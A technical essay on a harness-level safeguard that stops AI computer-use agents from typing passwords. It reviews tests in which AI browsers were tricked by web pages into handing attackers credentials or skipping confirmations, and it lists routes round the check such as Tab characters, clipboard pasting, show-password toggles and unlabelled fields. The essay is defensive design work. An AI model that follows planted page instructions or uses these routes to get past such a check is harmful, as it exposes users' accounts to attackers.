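Refusing to type in password fields does not stop an agent from leaking credentials it can read elsewhere. The clearest example is a test that the security company LayerX calls BioShocking. LayerX made a web page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers and asked six products to solve it: ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Claude's Chrome extension. The last step sent the agent to the victim's work account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. All six copied login credentials for a remote computer from a file there and gave them to the attacker as the answer to the puzzle.

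LayerX used a test file with no real credentials and doesn't say how many times it ran the attack, so the result shows only that all six products were vulnerable at least once. It reported the problem to the vendors between October 2025 and January 2026. OpenAI fixed it in Atlas. Anthropic tried to, but LayerX says the patch failed. Perplexity closed the report, and the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma didn't respond. Most vendors still hadn't fixed it by the end of June, according to Android Authority's *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (2026).

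The secret went from an ordinary page to an ordinary answer box, with no password field at either end, so even a perfect password-field check would have allowed every step. A rule against typing secrets would cover this case only if the harness could recognise the copied text as a secret. LayerX suggests that the agent should ask before reading data from a signed-in account, which would have interrupted the theft earlier.

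The table applies a password-field refusal in the harness to all of these attacks.

| Test | What the agent did | Would the refusal have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Entered sensitive data in a fake login form | Only where the data was going into a recognised password field |
| 1Password | Typed a password from the vault into a fake login page | Yes, if the harness recognised the field |
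| Guardio, fake bank | Asked the user for their login and helped fill in the form | Not if the user typed the password |
| Guardio, fake shop | Filled in a saved address and card | No |
| Shapira and colleagues | Revealed a saved password and sent it to a server | No |
| Roesner and Kohlbrenner | Copied content from one site to another | No |
| LayerX | Copied credentials from a signed-in account | No |

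Comet may already refuse to type in password fields. When Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked it to type text into a page, it filled in ordinary boxes but not password fields. They couldn't tell whether this came from the model or from the software around it. LayerX and Zenity reported their attacks on Comet before that test, so Perplexity may have added the refusal after those reports. But the refusal wouldn't have prevented LayerX's attack or stopped Zenity's from reading secrets out of the vault.

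An agent that refuses to type a password will often ask the user to sign in instead. If the page is fake, as in the bank example, the user may type the password herself, and she may be less suspicious than usual because her own agent brought her there. When it refuses, the agent should therefore give the site's address and explain how it got there. A credential broker, such as a password manager, can do better if it checks the address before filling anything in.

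Asking for permission and then typing the password would interrupt the user for only a moment, but an agent that decides for itself when to ask may fail to do so. Shapira and colleagues found that OpenAI's Operator usually asked before posting a comment, but posted an attacker's comment without asking when the user said they were going for coffee and wanted the task handled "end-to-end". Jones and colleagues likewise found that attackers could get agents to skip confirmation steps. A harness that always asks doesn't have this weakness, but the user still has to read the question, and earlier research cited by Roesner and Kohlbrenner shows that people often miss warnings and get tired of permission prompts. Refusing to type the password doesn't rely on anyone's attention, though it blocks genuine logins as well as fake ones.

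Whether the refusal is worth that cost depends partly on how many login forms are fake. To take some invented numbers, suppose that:

- each refusal costs the owner a dollar's worth of time, because she has to sign in herself;
- a password typed into a fake page costs her $2,000 on average;
- the agent would fall for half of the fake pages it meets;
- the harness recognises the password field on half of those pages.

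The refusal then saves an average of $500 per fake page (0.5 × 0.5 × $2,000), so it pays for itself if more than about one login form in 500 is fake. If nobody is available to sign in and the owner loses a task worth $20, the threshold rises to one in 25.

The experiments provide some evidence of how often agents fall for fake pages but almost none of how often agents encounter them, because Guo and colleagues, 1Password and Guardio all put the threat directly in the agent's path. An agent that visits the same three supplier sites every month may never see a fake login, while one that reads email from strangers could see them regularly. A developer might reasonably let the first agent type passwords but not the second.

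How often the harness recognises the field is also uncertain, and on a phishing page the attacker decides how to label it. If the harness recognises only one fake password field in 20, instead of half of them, one in 50 of the login forms the agent meets has to be fake for the refusal to be worth a dollar each time.

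## How operating systems and browsers mark a password field

Whether the harness recognises a password field depends first on how the application labels it. Windows, macOS, Linux and Android each have a label for password fields, and a browser gives password fields on web pages the label used by the operating system it runs on.

The labels exist for people who use screen readers. Many screen readers can speak each key as the user presses it, which would reveal a password to anyone nearby. Microsoft's *AutomationElement.AutomationElementInformation.IsPassword Property* describes the Windows label as a way for a screen reader to determine whether to read a control's text aloud. The label therefore means that the text should stay hidden, but the text may not be a password, and the label doesn't forbid other programs to type there.

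In a role check, the harness reads the same label before typing and refuses to type if the label marks a password field.

### The label on each platform

| Platform | Label | Form of the label | Documented meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOS | `AXSecureTextField` | Subrole of a text field | The field hides the typed text |
| Windows | `IsPassword` | True-or-false property | The element contains protected content or a password |
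| Linux | `ATSPI_ROLE_PASSWORD_TEXT` | Role | The text is a password, or the screen doesn't show it |
| Android | `isPassword()` | True-or-false flag | The element is a password |
| Web page | `type="password"` | HTML attribute | The browser should obscure the text |

On a Mac, the standard password control is NSSecureTextField, which Apple describes as "A text field that hides the typed text." Its role is `AXTextField`, the same as for any one-line text box, and only its subrole, a more specific label, sets it apart. A tool that lists roles without subroles would not distinguish a password box from a browser's address bar. Apple's newer toolkit has an equivalent control, which Apple's *SecureField* page suggests for passwords "and other sensitive information", so even a correctly labeled field may not be for a password.

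Windows marks a password field with a property instead, `IsPassword`, which is false by default according to Microsoft's *Automation Element Property Identifiers*. A harness that reads "false" can't tell whether the developer made an ordinary text box or built a password box and never set the property, so "true" is much better evidence that a field is for passwords than "false" is that it isn't. Microsoft also tells programs to stop echoing keys when a protected field has the keyboard focus, and warns that trying to read the field's contents may cause an error. It gives no such instruction about typing into the field.

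Linux desktops use an accessibility interface called AT-SPI, which gives password fields their own role. The *AtspiRole* reference from GTK, a common Linux toolkit, lists it as role 40, separate from `ATSPI_ROLE_ENTRY` for ordinary text boxes. A harness on Linux therefore needs to read only the role, but it must account for the role also covering other text that isn't shown on screen.

Some agents operate mobile apps. On Android, `isPassword()` gets "whether this node is a password", according to the Android reference. A node is one entry in the accessibility tree, and nodes may not match the controls on the screen one to one. Android Developers explains that a control built from scratch can report its own set of nodes, so the password label for such a control is only as accurate as its developer's code.

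Jetpack Compose, a newer Android toolkit, has separate settings for two facts that other platforms tend to combine. According to Composables' *password*, one setting marks a field as a credential field, and another, `isPasswordObfuscated`, records whether dots currently hide the text. If the user reveals the password, only the second changes. Neither setting draws the dots, so an app can hide the text without marking the field as a credential field, or mark the field without hiding the text.

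### What the browser adds

A browser tells the operating system what each field on a web page is, and the browser's developers decide which role each type of field gets. Diggs (2009), in *Expose password field with role of PASSWORD_TEXT*, reported that the Linux version of WebKit, the engine behind Safari, gave password inputs the role of an ordinary entry box. A check based on role alone would have let an agent type into any web password field in that browser. WebKit's developers corrected the role, and one of WebKit's tests now treats an HTML password input as a secure text field. Mozilla changed Firefox on the Mac to set the secure subrole, and copied Safari in returning an empty value when another program asks for the field's contents.

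That empty value protects the password only from programs that use the operating system's tree, not from browser agents that read the page itself.

Two later WebKit bugs show how much depends on the browser. The first concerned a function that inserts text for assistive tools, such as dictation software for people who can't use a keyboard. Wilcock (2022), in *AX: AccessibilityObject::insertText does not insert any text into password fields*, reported that the function did nothing in password fields. WebKit's developers treated this as a defect and fixed it the same day, presumably because people who rely on such tools also have to log in. The bug would also have stopped an AI agent's harness from using this function to fill in a password field. Now that it is fixed, the harness needs its own check to prevent this.

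The second bug involved autofilled text. WebKit can obscure an input's contents after autofill even if the page's author didn't make it a password input. Wilcock (2023), in *WebKit AX APIs expose secure text that is visibly hidden through HTMLInputElement::isAutoFilledAndObscured*, found that the accessibility interface still exposed the obscured text. The fix replaced WebKit's test for a password field with a test for a secure field, which is either a password input or an input that the browser has both filled in and obscured.

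Since then, Safari has been able to mark an ordinary text box as secure when autofill runs and unmark it later, without any change to the page's HTML. A harness that checks the field's role will refuse to type there while the text is obscured. That is probably the right result, since the browser hid the text for a reason. But because the labels can change, the harness can't read them once when the page loads and rely on them for the rest of the task.

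### Why ARIA has no password role

Web developers often build their own controls instead of using the ones in HTML. ARIA, a vocabulary that W3C maintains, lets them describe such a control to screen readers by adding a role, such as `checkbox` or `slider`. ARIA has no role for a password box, so a developer who builds one from a plain text input and a script that draws dots can't label it as a password in ARIA.

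W3C's ARIA group considered a password role at least twice. An early ARIA draft included one called "secret". Leventhal (2007), in *Restore the secret role?*, argued for restoring it, partly because it would map neatly to the Linux password role. The group closed the question within two weeks, noting that Firefox had worked around the problem.

Joanmarie Diggs formally raised the idea again in January 2016. Rich Schwerdtfeger, who chaired the group, made the case for it in *Security Evaluation Request* (2016). Companies were already building custom password boxes, and screen readers could not recognise them. With markup such as `<input type="text" role="password">`, the browser could pass on to the screen reader that the page's author intended the box for a password. The page's author, not the browser, would still be responsible for hiding the text.

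Critics objected mainly to that division of responsibility. Craig (2016), who worked on accessibility at Apple, pointed out that browsers save what people type in text boxes, often on disk, and offer it again later. They don't do this with real password inputs, but they would with text boxes that only had a password role, which he described as plain text fields "masquerading as password fields". Zehe (2016), of Mozilla, described a blind person typing a password on a laptop in an airport. She can be fairly sure that the browser shows dots in a real password input, but with a custom one she depends on the page's author to hide the text, and she can't look at the screen to check.

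Craig's objection partly assumes that real password inputs have guaranteed protections, but they have fewer than one might think. Cooper (2016), of W3C, noted that the HTML 5.1 standard said little about what a browser must protect. Browsers do treat these inputs more carefully, but largely by choice.

Another objection applies directly to agents. Vyas (2016), also of Mozilla, suggested that sites avoid `type="password"`, for example to stop password managers from saving the password or to avoid a browser warning about unencrypted pages. If ARIA offered a password role, browsers and password managers would start treating it like the HTML type, so the same sites would avoid the role too.

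The same could happen with role checks. If agents refuse to type in any field marked `type="password"`, a company that wants agents to log in to its site has a reason to use a plain text box instead, and a criminal who runs a fake login page has an even stronger reason. Many developers would still use the standard input because it works, but a role check becomes less reliable as more people stand to gain from evading it.

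Gidley (2016), of the security company Irdeto, raised the opposite concern, that a standard role would help a malicious browser extension find passwords. He thought it would make minimal practical difference, since an attacker can already look for the word "Password" next to a box. Brad Hill's more basic objection, in a message that Schwerdtfeger quoted, was that people can decide whether to trust a page only by looking at the address bar. The same is true of an agent, because the label that marks a box as secret will be the same on a bank's real login page and on a perfect copy of it.

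Craig suggested a narrower feature that would only tell screen readers to stop echoing keys, and McCathie Nevile thought that browsers might have to recognise a password role for it to be reliable. But supporters found few examples of people who needed the role. At the meeting recorded in W3C's *Accessible Rich Internet Applications Working Group Teleconference* (2016), Diggs said that the usually productive mailing list for users of Orca, a Linux screen reader, "didn't even find much". The group postponed the role to ARIA 2.0. Schwerdtfeger's *Decision: Move the ARIA Password Role to ARIA 2.0* (2016) records ten votes in favour and no objections.

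Ten years later, the gap still causes problems for developers who use the standard input. In *TextBox type="password" renders role="textbox"* (2026), a user named Charles complained that a commercial toolkit gave its password inputs the ARIA role `textbox`, although W3C's rules assign them no role. A harness that identifies fields by ARIA role would treat these inputs as ordinary text boxes, so in a browser it should also read the HTML `type` attribute.

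### macOS secure input

macOS has a second mechanism that developers sometimes mistake for a block on typing. While secure input is on, macOS keeps other programs from reading what the user types, which defeats many keyloggers, the programs that record keystrokes. According to CocoaDev, a wiki for Mac programmers, NSSecureTextField switches it on when the field gains focus and restores the previous setting afterwards. An application can also switch it on itself. *feat: Add Secure Keyboard Entry APIs in macOS*, documentation for the app-building toolkit Electron, says this prevents other processes from intercepting passwords. It doesn't mention other processes sending keystrokes, which is what an agent does.

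Secure input seems to interfere with some synthetic keystrokes, but the evidence is patchy. Glama's *mac-use-mcp* reproduces the manual of an open-source tool that lets a model control a Mac. The manual lists password fields blocking synthetic keyboard events as a limitation, but its troubleshooting advice refers only to some password fields. Thermalexposure (2025), in *Secure Input Bug is so annoying*, complained on 1Password's forum that shortcuts assigned to mouse buttons stopped working while 1Password was active and worked again when it closed. This doesn't prove that macOS rejects synthetic keystrokes, because software that sends shortcuts may also need to read input.

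Even where the block works, an agent can get round it by pasting. The manual for mac-use-mcp recommends putting the text on the clipboard and pressing Command-V. According to the description of the tool's typing command, quoted in PolicyLayer's *type_text*, the command checks for secure input and, if it is active, returns a note suggesting the clipboard. This check is a password-field detector, or close to one, and the developer uses it to help the model type in those fields.

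A harness could use the same signal to refuse, but only as supporting evidence. Secure input applies to the whole system, not one field, and it can be on for reasons unrelated to the agent's target. A 1Password employee told Thermalexposure that the app should switch it on only for certain fields, such as the one on its lock screen, and not while running in the background, but Thermalexposure reported otherwise. Secure input being off is only weak evidence that the target isn't a password field, because Electron leaves it off by default and a custom password box may never turn it on.

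### A role check, step by step

The computer-use guides from OpenAI, Anthropic, Nous Research, UiPath, OpenWork and Cua don't describe a harness that reads a field's label before typing and refuses if the label marks the field as secret, and neither does the manual for mac-use-mcp. The steps that follow are therefore a design that uses documented interfaces, and nobody has published a test of it.

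When the model requests an action that would put text into a field, the harness does the following:

1. Find the target. For keystrokes and pasting, this is the element with the keyboard focus. For an action that sets a value directly, it is the element named in the request.
2. Ask the operating system or the browser for the target's current label.
3. If the label marks a password field, refuse, cancel the rest of the batch, and tell the model to hand over to the user.
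4. If there is no readable label, apply a separate rule for unlabelled fields.
5. Otherwise, insert a small piece of the text.
6. Confirm that the target still has the focus and that its label hasn't changed. If either check fails, return to step 1 with the remaining text.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 until no text is left.

On Windows, the harness would find the element whose `HasKeyboardFocus` property is true and read its `IsPassword` property. For step 6, it can compare the element's `RuntimeId`, a list of numbers that identifies the element. Microsoft warns that Windows can reuse these numbers over time, so they are suitable for a comparison a few milliseconds later but not for a permanent record.

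In the billing page batch, the harness lets the model fill in the username and click the password box, then blocks it from typing the password. Step 3 cancels the whole batch because, if it cancelled only that action, the next one would press Enter and submit the form with an empty password, and a few repeats might lock the account. If the message to the model mentions the clipboard, as the note from mac-use-mcp does, a model still trying to complete the task will probably try using it.

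The harness has to apply the check to every way of entering text:

- **Typed strings.** A string can contain a Tab character, which moves the focus. If the model clicks the username box and types the name, a Tab and the password as one string, a check at the start sees only the username box. The harness should split the string at every Tab and Enter and check again after each.
- **Single keys.** A model can spell out a password with a series of key presses. The check must cover any key that produces a character, while still allowing Tab and Escape so that the agent can leave the field.
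- **Pasting.** The harness can recognise Command-V or Ctrl-V, but the model may also click Paste in a menu. mac-use-mcp has a separate tool for clicking menu items by name. The simplest solution is to refuse menu commands while a password field has the focus.
- **Dragging.** Some applications let the user drag selected text into a box. The target is then whatever lies under the pointer when the agent releases the button, which may not be the element with the focus.
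- **Setting a value.** For `form_input`, `set_value` and WebKit's text-insertion function, the harness reads the label of the element that the command names, wherever the focus is.
- **Scripts.** The check belongs with the other permission rules, inside the functions that the model's script calls. The script must also have no way to run its own code in the page, because that code could fill the box without calling those functions.

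Autofill isn't on this list because it falls under the login rule.

### Between the check and the keystroke

The focus can move after the harness reads the label and before it finishes typing. Programmers call this kind of error a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. If a harness sends one character every 10 milliseconds, a 300-character message takes three seconds. In that time, a page's script can move the focus, the user can click somewhere else, or the email program can open a window asking for a password. If the focus moves to a password field and the harness checked only at the start, it types the rest of the message there.

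Checking before every character would reduce the exposure from three seconds to about 10 milliseconds. But each check is a request to another application, so a slow application would make typing slow. A reasonable compromise is to check every few characters and immediately after any key that can move the focus. Setting the value directly avoids the focus problem, but the label can still change just before the text arrives. Only the operating system or the application could eliminate the exposure completely, by applying the rule when it receives the text.

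An attacker who controls a fake login page doesn't need to exploit this gap, since he can use an unlabelled box and leave the focus where it is. When the focus moves by accident, the stray text is usually part of an email or a search, and the worst result may be a failed login. The Tab character is more dangerous because, if the harness checks only once per string, a deceived model can use it to put text in a password field every time.

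A stale label has the same effect as a late check. In *Password field should have ATK_ROLE_PASSWORD_TEXT; not ATK_ROLE_TEXT* (2012), Diggs reported that Orca was echoing the keys people pressed in the password box on the login screen of GNOME, a Linux desktop. The box changed its role while the program was running, and the developers traced the fault to AT-SPI, which kept a copy of the old role and never updated it. They fixed this the next day, but until then any program that relied on the copy got the wrong role, however often it checked.

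Windows offers both a current and a stored version of the label. Microsoft's *IUIAutomationElement::get_CachedIsPassword method (uiautomationclient.h)* documents the stored one, which is quicker to read but may be out of date. Android delivers each node as a snapshot that doesn't change when the screen does. On both systems, the harness should request fresh information just before it types, rather than use the list of elements it sent to the model with the last screenshot, because the model may have taken several seconds to respond.

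Checking the field again after the last character can stop the agent from pressing Enter, and it lets the harness warn the user that a password may need changing. It can't undo a mistake, since the page's scripts can read the text as it arrives.

### Labels that mislead

A "show password" button can defeat the role check. An agent may click it before typing, because a model that sees only dots can't tell whether it typed correctly. On many web pages, the button changes the input's type from `password` to `text`. The browser then reports an ordinary text box, and the role check allows the agent to type a password into it. Linux applications can behave the same way. When the developers investigated Diggs's report, they wrote a small test program with a button that showed or hid the text, and the role switched between "text" and "password text" with each press.

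Once a harness has seen a password label on a field, it should treat the field as a password field until the page or window closes, even if the label changes. This requires a reliable way to identify the field, and it doesn't help if the page shows the password from the start. Compose's approach on Android is better because the credential label stays in place while the text is visible. If other platforms did the same, the harness wouldn't need to remember earlier labels.

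The check misses one-time codes in plain text boxes, although the label is correct in that the text doesn't need hiding. A developer can add `autocomplete="one-time-code"` to the HTML so that the browser suggests the code from a text message, but this hint doesn't reach the operating system intact. According to W3C's table of how browsers should translate HTML, the `autocomplete` attribute has no equivalent in the main Windows interface or on the Mac. On Linux, it becomes a general note that the box supports autocompletion, which would be equally true of a box for a street address.

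A harness that can read the page's HTML could check for the attribute and refuse to type the code. A harness that works only through the operating system can't check for it, so its developer must either let the agent enter codes or find another way to recognise the box.

The role check makes the opposite error when a field hides text that isn't a password. MDN's form for a Social Security number is one example, and the documentation for macOS, Windows and Linux explicitly allows for others. Suppose an agent is filling in a payroll form for the invoice owner's new employee, and the form hides the tax number behind dots. The role check stops the agent, so the owner has to type the nine digits herself. Many people would accept that, since a tax number also deserves protection. Stopping the agent is harder to defend when the hidden text is the name of a surprise gift or the placeholder password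 in a developer's test build.

The label alone isn't enough to tell these cases apart. As with dummy passwords, a developer could add narrow exceptions, such as one for the tax number field in one payroll program, but shouldn't leave them to the model's judgement. The user could approve each exception in advance.

Terminals, the text windows in which programmers type commands, are misleading in another way. AT-SPI correctly gives a whole terminal window the role `ATSPI_ROLE_TERMINAL`, but that role stays the same whether the program inside is waiting for a file name or an administrator's password.

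## Where the accessibility signal is missing

A terminal at least reports a role. Other software gives the harness no role for the field at all. When a role check asks about the field that the agent is about to type in, it can get four answers:

- Secret: the label marks a password field.
- Ordinary: the tree lists the field as a text box, with no secret mark.
- Undescribed: the application returns a tree, but the field isn't in it, or is only part of some larger, vaguer item.
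- No answer: there is no tree, or the query fails.

An undescribed field and a failed query both leave the harness without a label, and a careless check treats both cases as ordinary fields. The shortest way to write the check is "if the label marks a password field, refuse; otherwise, type", which lets the harness type even when it has no information about the field. The log may then record that the check ran and found no password field, which would reassure anyone who reviewed it later.

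A safer check treats a field as ordinary only after finding the element and confirming that it is a text box and is not marked as secret.

Screen readers can fail in the same way. In *1Password 7.6.776 beta, NVDA doesn't announce on the unlock view*, a blind user reported that NVDA, a screen reader for Windows, spoke the keys of his password aloud at 1Password's unlock screen instead of saying "star" for each one. Narrator, Microsoft's own screen reader, worked properly. One possible cause is that Narrator got a label marking the field as secret and NVDA didn't. Without that label, a screen reader that speaks every key by default will read the password aloud.

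Some agents can keep typing in a window whose accessibility tree is missing, even though the harness can no longer check it for password fields. According to MacStories' *OpenAI's New Codex App Has the Best 'Computer Use' Feature* (2026), Codex on the Mac works mainly from the accessibility tree but can fall back on screenshots and clicks at coordinates. Macbeth, an open-source tool that lets agents operate a Mac, does much the same.

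### How many applications have a usable tree

In *Screen2AX*, Muryn, Sumyk and colleagues (2025) checked two samples of Mac applications by hand, plotting the elements in each accessibility tree over the screen. They called a tree full if it contained everything visible, in the right place and sensibly grouped, and partial if it had some elements but wrong positions or missing groups.

| Sample | Full tree | Partial tree | No usable tree |
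|---|---|---|---|
| 99 most popular free apps | 36.4% | 45.9% | 17.7% |
| 452 apps chosen at random from the Mac App Store and Brew Cask | 29.4% | 37.8% | 32.7% |

The paper's introduction gives different numbers for the random sample (33% full, 27% partial, 40% none), so the second row is only approximate. Muryn and colleagues also ignored whether the elements had descriptions, so they call their figures optimistic.

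Their last category includes apps whose tree contained only the close, minimise and maximise buttons. A query to one of these apps succeeds and returns three valid elements, so a harness that tests only whether the tree is empty would wrongly classify the app as readable.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, measured how often Android elements that show no text of their own have a written description. They used two collections of screens that researchers train and test agents on. In Rico, a 2017 collection of 66,261 screens from more than 9,300 free apps, 17.74% of the elements that needed a description had one. In the 49,822 screens they analysed from AndroidControl, a 2024 collection, the share was 57.27%. They warn against reading the difference as progress over time, because AndroidControl's creators chose fewer and probably better-maintained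 apps.

Input controls, such as text fields, checkboxes and switches, had descriptions least often in both collections, at 2.20% and 27.21%. Counting the grey hint text inside a text field as a description raised the second figure only to 30.99%. These numbers suggest that a harness which can't read Android's password flag will often have no name such as "Password" to fall back on. They don't measure how often a role check fails, because a text field without a description can still have the flag.

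Neither study counted password fields, so an app with a partial tree may still label its login form correctly, and one with a full tree may contain a custom password box that isn't marked as secret. An agent that works mostly in one browser will also meet fewer unlabelled fields than a random sample of Mac apps would suggest. Still, people who build agents don't rely on the tree being there. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark for computer-use agents, bases its main results on screenshots alone so that they don't depend on every application providing clean data about its interface.

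### Why the tree is missing

Most applications build their windows from the operating system's controls, which come with accessibility roles. A game or a 3D modelling program usually asks the system for an empty surface and paints every button on it. The system then has only a picture, with no list of controls, unless the developer builds an accessibility tree separately. Cua, whose driver carries out actions for Hermes, reports in its *Known limits* that the tree for the main view of Blender, a 3D program, contains nothing to act on, although the window is visible. If a game paints its own password box and the dots that hide the text, the harness can't distinguish that box from one for naming a character.

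*ScaleCUA* (2025), a project that collected training data for agents, found that several built-in Mac utilities, most notably System Settings, also draw controls in private layers with no corresponding accessibility tree. The researchers recovered the missing controls by running a program that detects them in screenshots.

With a remote desktop, the application and its accessibility tree are on a server, which sends pictures of its screen to a viewer on the user's computer and receives clicks and keystrokes in return. The accessibility tree on the user's computer includes the viewer's window but not the controls in the picture. Microsoft documents this limitation in its automation tool, Power Automate, which can't identify the elements of an application that the user reaches only through Remote Desktop or its rival Citrix. A virtual machine, a simulated computer running in a window, causes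 the same problem when the harness runs outside it.

In a terminal, a password prompt is only text. On a Mac, the prompt from sudo, which runs a command with administrator rights, is a single word, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *How to recognise a genuine password request* (2025). Sudo also turns off echoing, so nothing appears as the user types, not even dots.

Other software can sometimes read whether echo is on. According to WezTerm's *detect_password_input = true*, the terminal program WezTerm changes its cursor to a lock when echo is off and the system is still collecting input a line at a time. The second condition excludes full-screen text editors, which also turn echo off but read each key as it arrives. A harness on the same machine could apply this test before typing.

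The test fails when the user has connected to another computer through ssh or is running tmux, which keeps several terminal sessions inside one window. Both create a second terminal inside the first, and WezTerm can read only the outer one's settings. Administrators often work this way, so the test is least reliable for the people whose passwords give the most access. This is a good reason for the restrictions OpenAI and Anthropic place on terminals.

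Ghostty, another terminal program, turns on macOS secure input when it detects a password prompt. A harness could treat secure input as a warning, but it often stays on longer than needed, according to *Secure Input on macOS* from the developers of Espanso, a program that expands typed abbreviations.

Applications based on Chromium can provide an accessibility tree, but they may not build one until another program requests it. Chromium's *How Chrome Accessibility Works, Part 2* gives part of the reason. For security, Chromium keeps each web page's contents in a separate, restricted process, but the operating system can query only the main browser process. Chromium therefore has to copy the page's tree to the main process, and it avoids that work when no program needs the result.

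Many desktop programs inherit this behaviour through Electron. According to Electron's *Accessibility*, these programs turn accessibility on when they detect a screen reader. An agent's harness may not count as one. In Electron's *Special attribute for macOS accessibility*, a contributor complained that Electron apps were inaccessible unless VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader, was running. The contributor proposed a setting, `AXManualAccessibility`, that any other program could turn on, and Electron adopted it.

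A harness should therefore turn the setting on, wait, and query an Electron app again before giving up on it. The app takes a moment to build its accessibility tree, and a query sent too early may return little more than the title bar. The timing matters because a newly installed chat program often shows its login form first.

Custom controls are harder to fix from outside. *Tactile* (2026), which describes a system that operates computers mainly through accessibility data, lists controls with a role but no name, and custom views that appear in the accessibility tree as one large container with nothing useful inside. Muryn and colleagues found developers who had built a button out of a generic table cell and attached the click behaviour by hand. A text box built this way may reach the harness as a "group". A careful check should treat it as unlabelled, because that role doesn't show whether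 the control is a password field or an ordinary text box.

### The same application with and without a tree

Some applications lose their accessibility tree while they are running, so a harness can't rely on a list made by testing each application once. Cua documents a case on the Mac that depends on which virtual desktop, or Space, the user is viewing.

From macOS 14 onwards, the system strips the accessibility detail from windows built with SwiftUI, Apple's newer toolkit, when they are on any Space but the current one. Suppose a SwiftUI login form is on the current Space, and the harness reads the secure label and refuses to type. The user then switches to another Space while the agent continues in the background. The next query returns a tree with only the menu bar in it, or only the application itself. If the harness treats an undescribed field as ordinary and can still send keys to that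 window, it will now allow the password it blocked before.

Cua's driver reports this state by adding `off_space: true` to its response, so a harness can check the flag and treat the short tree as unreliable. Cua's *Troubleshoot* advises either switching to the window's Space, which restores the tree but interrupts the user, or choosing an application built with AppKit, Apple's older toolkit. macOS also leaves off-Space AppKit windows out of the application's window list, but according to Cua's *Platform support*, the driver can recover such a window by searching for its identification number. It searches the first 2,000 element numbers and returns an error if the window is not among them.

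On Linux, the older window system, X11, lets one program send keystrokes to another program's window. The newer one, Wayland, was designed to prevent this. Cua's *Linux and Wayland* explains that the driver instead uses the accessibility interface to have the application itself insert text in a field. If a field in a background window doesn't support this, the driver refuses to type and returns `background_unavailable`.

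On Wayland, missing accessibility data can block the typing as well as the check, but this is not a reliable safeguard. Cua suggests bringing the window to the front where the desktop allows it, or running the application through XWayland, a compatibility layer that restores X11's behaviour. Either change lets keystrokes through without adding a label. The driver can presumably fill a password box directly if the box has good accessibility support, so Wayland gives no protection there unless the harness checks the role.

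Cinnamon, a Linux desktop, leaves accessibility off, and Cua doesn't switch it on because doing so starts the Orca screen reader or conflicts with the desktop's settings. Some applications then return an empty accessibility tree, while screenshots still work. A missing Accessibility permission on the Mac is less dangerous, because without it the agent can't type anywhere either.

### Failing open, failing closed and asking

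When a check is inconclusive, the harness needs a default. It can allow the typing (fail open), refuse it (fail closed), or ask the user.

Suppose a clinic's receptionist has an agent update 40 patients' addresses in a records system that she reaches through remote desktop and that runs on a hospital server. Each address has six text boxes, so the agent must fill in 240 boxes after entering a username and password. The local accessibility tree describes only the remote desktop viewer's window, so the harness cannot tell from the tree which box is the password box and which boxes belong to the address form.

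| Default | At the login screen | At the address form |
|---|---|---|
| Fail open | The agent types the username and password | The agent makes all 240 entries |
| Fail closed | The harness refuses both, and the receptionist signs in | The harness refuses all 240 entries |
| Ask every time | The receptionist can say no and sign in herself | The receptionist answers 240 questions |

Failing open lets the clinic's agent work without a password rule. The clinic may accept that for a records system it trusts, but the same default would apply to every other unlabelled field the agent encounters. A criminal could then evade the check by drawing a fake login form as a picture on a web page, because the browser's accessibility tree would contain a single image where the boxes appear to be.

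Failing closed keeps the agent from typing the password, but it also stops the whole job. At the earlier invented price of a dollar per refusal, the clinic pays $241 for refusals on the username and the addresses in order to block one password, and in this case the login page is genuine. The receptionist, or whoever manages the agent, would probably turn the check off within a day. The block is also incomplete, because the agent can still enter text by clicking the keys of an on-screen keyboard inside the remote session.

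Asking the receptionist before typing works well at the login screen, because she can see that a field is for a password when the harness can't, and she has to answer only once. At the address form, the harness would ask so often that she would soon approve every request without reading it. She could instead sign in herself and then approve typing in that window for the rest of the task. That approval would still apply if the records system logged her out after 15 minutes and showed the login screen in the same window.

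The damage at that point depends on whether the agent has the password. If the receptionist never gave it her password, the worst it can do is type part of an address into the password box and perhaps lock her account after a few attempts. If the password is in the prompt, the agent may well use it. Approving a whole window is therefore reasonable only if the agent has no password to type there. The approval should also expire when the connection drops or after a few minutes without activity.

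If nobody is there to answer, the agent has to refuse instead of asking, as Hermes does when it runs on a schedule. An overnight run of the clinic's addresses would need advance approval for that one application only, with no password in the prompt.

The harness can use different defaults for different kinds of software, because it can recognise some kinds without reading their contents. Microsoft's *Desktop recorder automatically switches to image recording* describes how Power Automate detects when the pointer is over a Remote Desktop or Citrix window and switches to working from images. A harness could use the same kind of test to ask the user before typing in remote-desktop windows, refuse to type in terminals, and allow typing in a game that has no login. Refusing is the better default for an application it doesn't recognise, since a user who needs that application can add it to the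 list.

The clinic may also be able to recover the accessibility tree. Power Automate can run a small program inside the remote session, where the controls are real, and Microsoft says each virtual desktop then has its own tree of elements. A role check that used this program could read the password label on the records system's login form, refuse to type there, and allow the 240 address entries without asking for confirmation.

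This needs the hospital's cooperation. Citrix's *Power Automate agent for virtual desktops doesn't work in ICA/HDX session* explains that a default security policy has blocked the channel Microsoft's program uses since version 2109 of the software on Citrix's remote machines. Citrix's fix is to disable the policy. Windows also has a setting that lets programs on the local computer read controls on the server. *Allow UI Automation redirection*, a copy of Microsoft's description, says the setting works for single remote applications but not yet for full Remote Desktop sessions. Tenable's *Ensure 'Allow UI Automation redirection' is set to 'Disabled'*, which reproduces a security guideline, recommends turning the setting off. A hospital that follows such guidelines may decline both changes, which would leave the clinic's harness with only the picture to work from.

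## Judging an unlabelled field from the screen and the context

The receptionist sees the same image of the login screen that the harness receives, but she can tell which box is for her password because she reads the word next to it and knows the system has just logged her out. A field classifier, a model or set of rules that estimates whether an unlabelled field takes a secret, has to use similar clues and finish before the first keystroke.

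### Clues on and off the screen

An empty password box looks like any other empty box, and the dots appear only after somebody has typed in it, which is usually too late for an agent deciding whether to type. A harness could enter one meaningless character, check whether a dot or a letter appears, and delete it. But some applications react to every character, and a terminal's password prompt would show nothing.

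The surrounding words are more useful. Firefox has a classifier that finds fields where the user is choosing a new password, so the browser can offer to generate one. According to Mozilla's *Use field labels and attributes to determine new-password field types*, it looks for signal words in several languages, reads the nearest heading, and checks for nearby "forgot password" and "remember me" controls.

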